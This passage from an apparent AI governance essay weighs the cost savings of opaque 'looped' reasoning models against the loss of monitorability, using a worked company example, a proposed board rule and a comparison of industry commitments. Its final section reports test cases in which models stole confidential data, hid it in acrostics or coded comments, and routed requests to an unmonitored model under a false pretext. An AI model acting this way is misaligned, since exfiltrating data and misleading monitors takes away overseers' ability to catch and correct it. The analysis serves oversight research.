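In the middle column, B is 400 × 0.15 + 5 = 65 and the expected yearly cost of going back is 0.1 × 0.69 × 400 = 28, so the threshold is 93. The saving is 80. Fernhill should adopt the design everywhere on the low inputs and wait on the others. The middle result is close, and competition could reverse it. If there is an even chance that a rival moves within a year, and a latecomer loses 5% of the gain, step six's adjustment lowers the middle threshold to 70, which is less than the saving.

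But Fernhill can choose different models for different products. About 70% of its serving costs come from answering questions, translating and summarising without tools or stored memories. Fernhill estimates that these uses account for only a tenth of B. It could use the looped model for them and keep its legible model for agents. Running two models would cost an extra $20 million a year, but the reversal cost would fall to $20 million, $50 million or $100 million, because Fernhill would mostly be moving traffic to a model it already runs.

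| Millions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on low-stakes uses | 28 | 56 | 84 |
| Saving after paying for two models | 8 | 36 | 64 |
| Threshold | 1 | 10 | 54 |
| Saving minus threshold | +7 | +26 | +10 |

The split beats waiting in all three columns. It could still lose money if the saving were low and the danger high, so Fernhill should start with a small share of the traffic and measure the saving.

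For agents alone, the middle saving is $24 million a year, which is below the threshold of $63 million even after the adjustment for rivals. The agents should therefore stay on the legible model. Averaging all the products had hidden this, because the large saving on safe uses offset the danger from agents.

A contained trial on agents looks worthwhile too. Fernhill thinks it would raise the chance of learning the truth within a year from 20% to 50%. In step five's model, this raises the value of waiting from $149 million to $189 million. The trial would cost $10 million a year plus $2 million for monitoring, or about $15 million by the time the answer is likely to arrive.

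Low-stakes use could still make it easier for Fernhill to drift into using the looped model for agents, and part of the larger reversal cost would then count as a cost of this first step. In the high column, a rise of just four percentage points in the chance of drifting would cancel the $10 million advantage. Fernhill therefore needs a condition that it can't quietly reinterpret.

It gets the number from the same formula. Suppose the trial lowers p for agents to 2%. On the middle inputs, their saving would then cover the expected harm and the cost of going back if the looped design averted at most 4 percentage points less harm than the legible one. Fernhill sets the condition at 3 points to leave some room for error, and its board adopts this rule in January 2027:

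1. **Limit.** No model that uses tools or stored memories may have more than twice the opaque serial depth of Fernhill's January 2027 legible model. On a fixed set of sabotage tests, monitors must catch at least 90% of what they caught for that model, with no more false alarms. This floor applies whatever causes the decline.
2. **Low-stakes use.** The looped model may serve requests without tools or stored memories, and customers may not connect it to tools. It starts with 10% of this traffic and expands after three months only if it has cut serving costs by at least 10%.
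3. **Switching.** Agents may use the looped model only if outside testers put p at 2% or less and find that monitors avert no more than 3 percentage points less harm than they do with the legible model. Half of the tests must involve misbehaviour that the monitors have not seen in training. Meeting this condition lifts the depth limit for that model, but not the floor on monitoring.
4. **Review.** Fernhill estimates p, λ, R and the saving again every quarter and before each release. If the trial has not met the switching condition by January 2029, the board must either pay for a new trial with a stated purpose or drop the design for agents.
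5. **Decision.** The safety team runs the tests, an outside reviewer confirms the results and a board committee decides. The head of safety can stop the looped model at once. Only the full board can loosen a limit, after 90 days' public notice, and never for a model that Fernhill has already trained.
6. **Way back.** Fernhill updates the legible model with every generation and keeps enough capacity to move all traffic to it within two weeks. It rehearses the move twice a year.

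People could dispute any of these numbers, but the rule would require them to do so before the results came in. It would also let an outsider check later whether Fernhill had followed it.

### How existing commitments compare

None of the main commitments and proposals from companies and researchers contains all of these parts.

| Commitment or proposal | Limit | Evidence for switching | Review | Who decides |
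|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statement on Astra | Promised but not stated | "New ways to demonstrate alignment generalization" | No date | OpenAI |
| Redwood Research's proposal | Each company publishes its own criteria | Each company states what tests it would require | About every six months | The company, with outsiders reviewing the evidence |
| *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* | None | None | Quarterly or with each model | The company |
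| Frontier Model Forum's brief | None | Interpretability that gives "similar levels of insight" | No date | The company |

OpenAI is the only leading developer to say it will refuse to go past some point, but, as Gizmodo noted, its statement doesn't define that point. Pachocki likewise writes in his essay that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", without saying what would make this necessary. In the system card, OpenAI promised more detail in the coming months.

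Redwood Research's proposal comes closest to a full rule. Under it, each company would publish which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would clear them and how it would weigh performance against monitorability. Companies would also publish any changes to this policy and roughly how much they are investing in risky designs. The main weakness is that a company could publish a very permissive policy and follow it perfectly. Still, critics could then attack the policy before the company built anything.

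*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* concentrates on the measurements. Its updated version, from November 2026, asks for five things:

- access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture
- a score for how readable the reasoning is
- tests of faithfulness
- the share of harmful behaviour that escapes monitors
- the improvement in monitoring that comes from reading the reasoning

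OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fully report only the last of these. That is encouraging for valuing legibility, because it is the closest published figure to m₁ − m₀. But the companies use different tests, so their results are not directly comparable. The paper also acknowledges that a developer could report falling scores and do nothing about them.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief at least gives a condition for switching, but it depends on "similar levels of insight", which nobody has defined. The brief also gives an example of the trade-off: a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. Fernhill's design is a less clear-cut case, and companies most need a number for cases like that.

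Newer statements deal mainly with access. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Google DeepMind has said it may share raw reasoning with outsiders if this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective. In October Anthropic said it would "generally seek" to share architectural information that was "highly relevant" to a risk assessment, but warned of leaks. Each company would decide for itself whether its condition is met. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, go further and want developers to show that any move away from chain of thought doesn't reduce monitorability. This would put the burden of proof on the company that wants to switch, as Fernhill's third clause does.

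TNW reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the monitorability reporting requested in the 2025 joint paper into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Unlike a reader of a system card, a regulator can ask follow-up questions. But a duty to report doesn't by itself limit what a company may build. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and Ansari points out that this threshold ignores computing done after training. Extra loops run while the model is in use would not count towards it.

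A company may also have several sets of rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, while its older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone writing a limit on lost legibility should specify which document it belongs to and what happens if the two conflict.

### How rules fail

A rule is easiest to break when people decide what it means after seeing the results. In March 2026 OpenAI judged that models' control over their reasoning text was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time. It promised to report this control in future system cards, and it did so when the results were bad. In reasoning texts of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about what to write 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

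OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was better aligned than its predecessor and that most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers had told it to evade monitors. That may have been the right decision. But if OpenAI had said in March that a score above, say, 30% would require a special review, outsiders could have judged whether it followed its own rule. Without that, they can't tell whether Astra came close to any limit OpenAI had or passed it.

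A rule can also fail without anyone breaking it, as with the repeated doublings in step one. If monitors catch 80% of sabotage and a company allows that rate to fall by up to 4 percentage points with each new model, it could be down to 60% after five releases. Fernhill avoids this by comparing every model with the one from January 2027.

Proxies cause subtler trouble because a rule that looks only at a score can count worse concealment as an improvement. Astra scored better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when monitors could see only the models' actions. In one test, both models stole the same confidential figures while writing a conference summary. Sol hid them in places such as acrostics and image data, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments. OpenAI's researchers said that monitors caught Astra more often because it was worse at hiding the theft.

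Good test results are also of little use if the monitor isn't running, as it wasn't during the attack on Hugging Face. Even a working monitor may accept a bad excuse. In one sabotage test, Astra sent a request to an unmonitored model and described this as a narrow, permitted test. A specialised monitor with access to the full record allowed the request.

Outside reviewers can make such failures harder to miss by choosing some of the tests themselves and keeping them secret until the model is finished. They should also check what share of the model's activity the monitors cover, and read a sample of cases whenever a score changes sharply in either direction.
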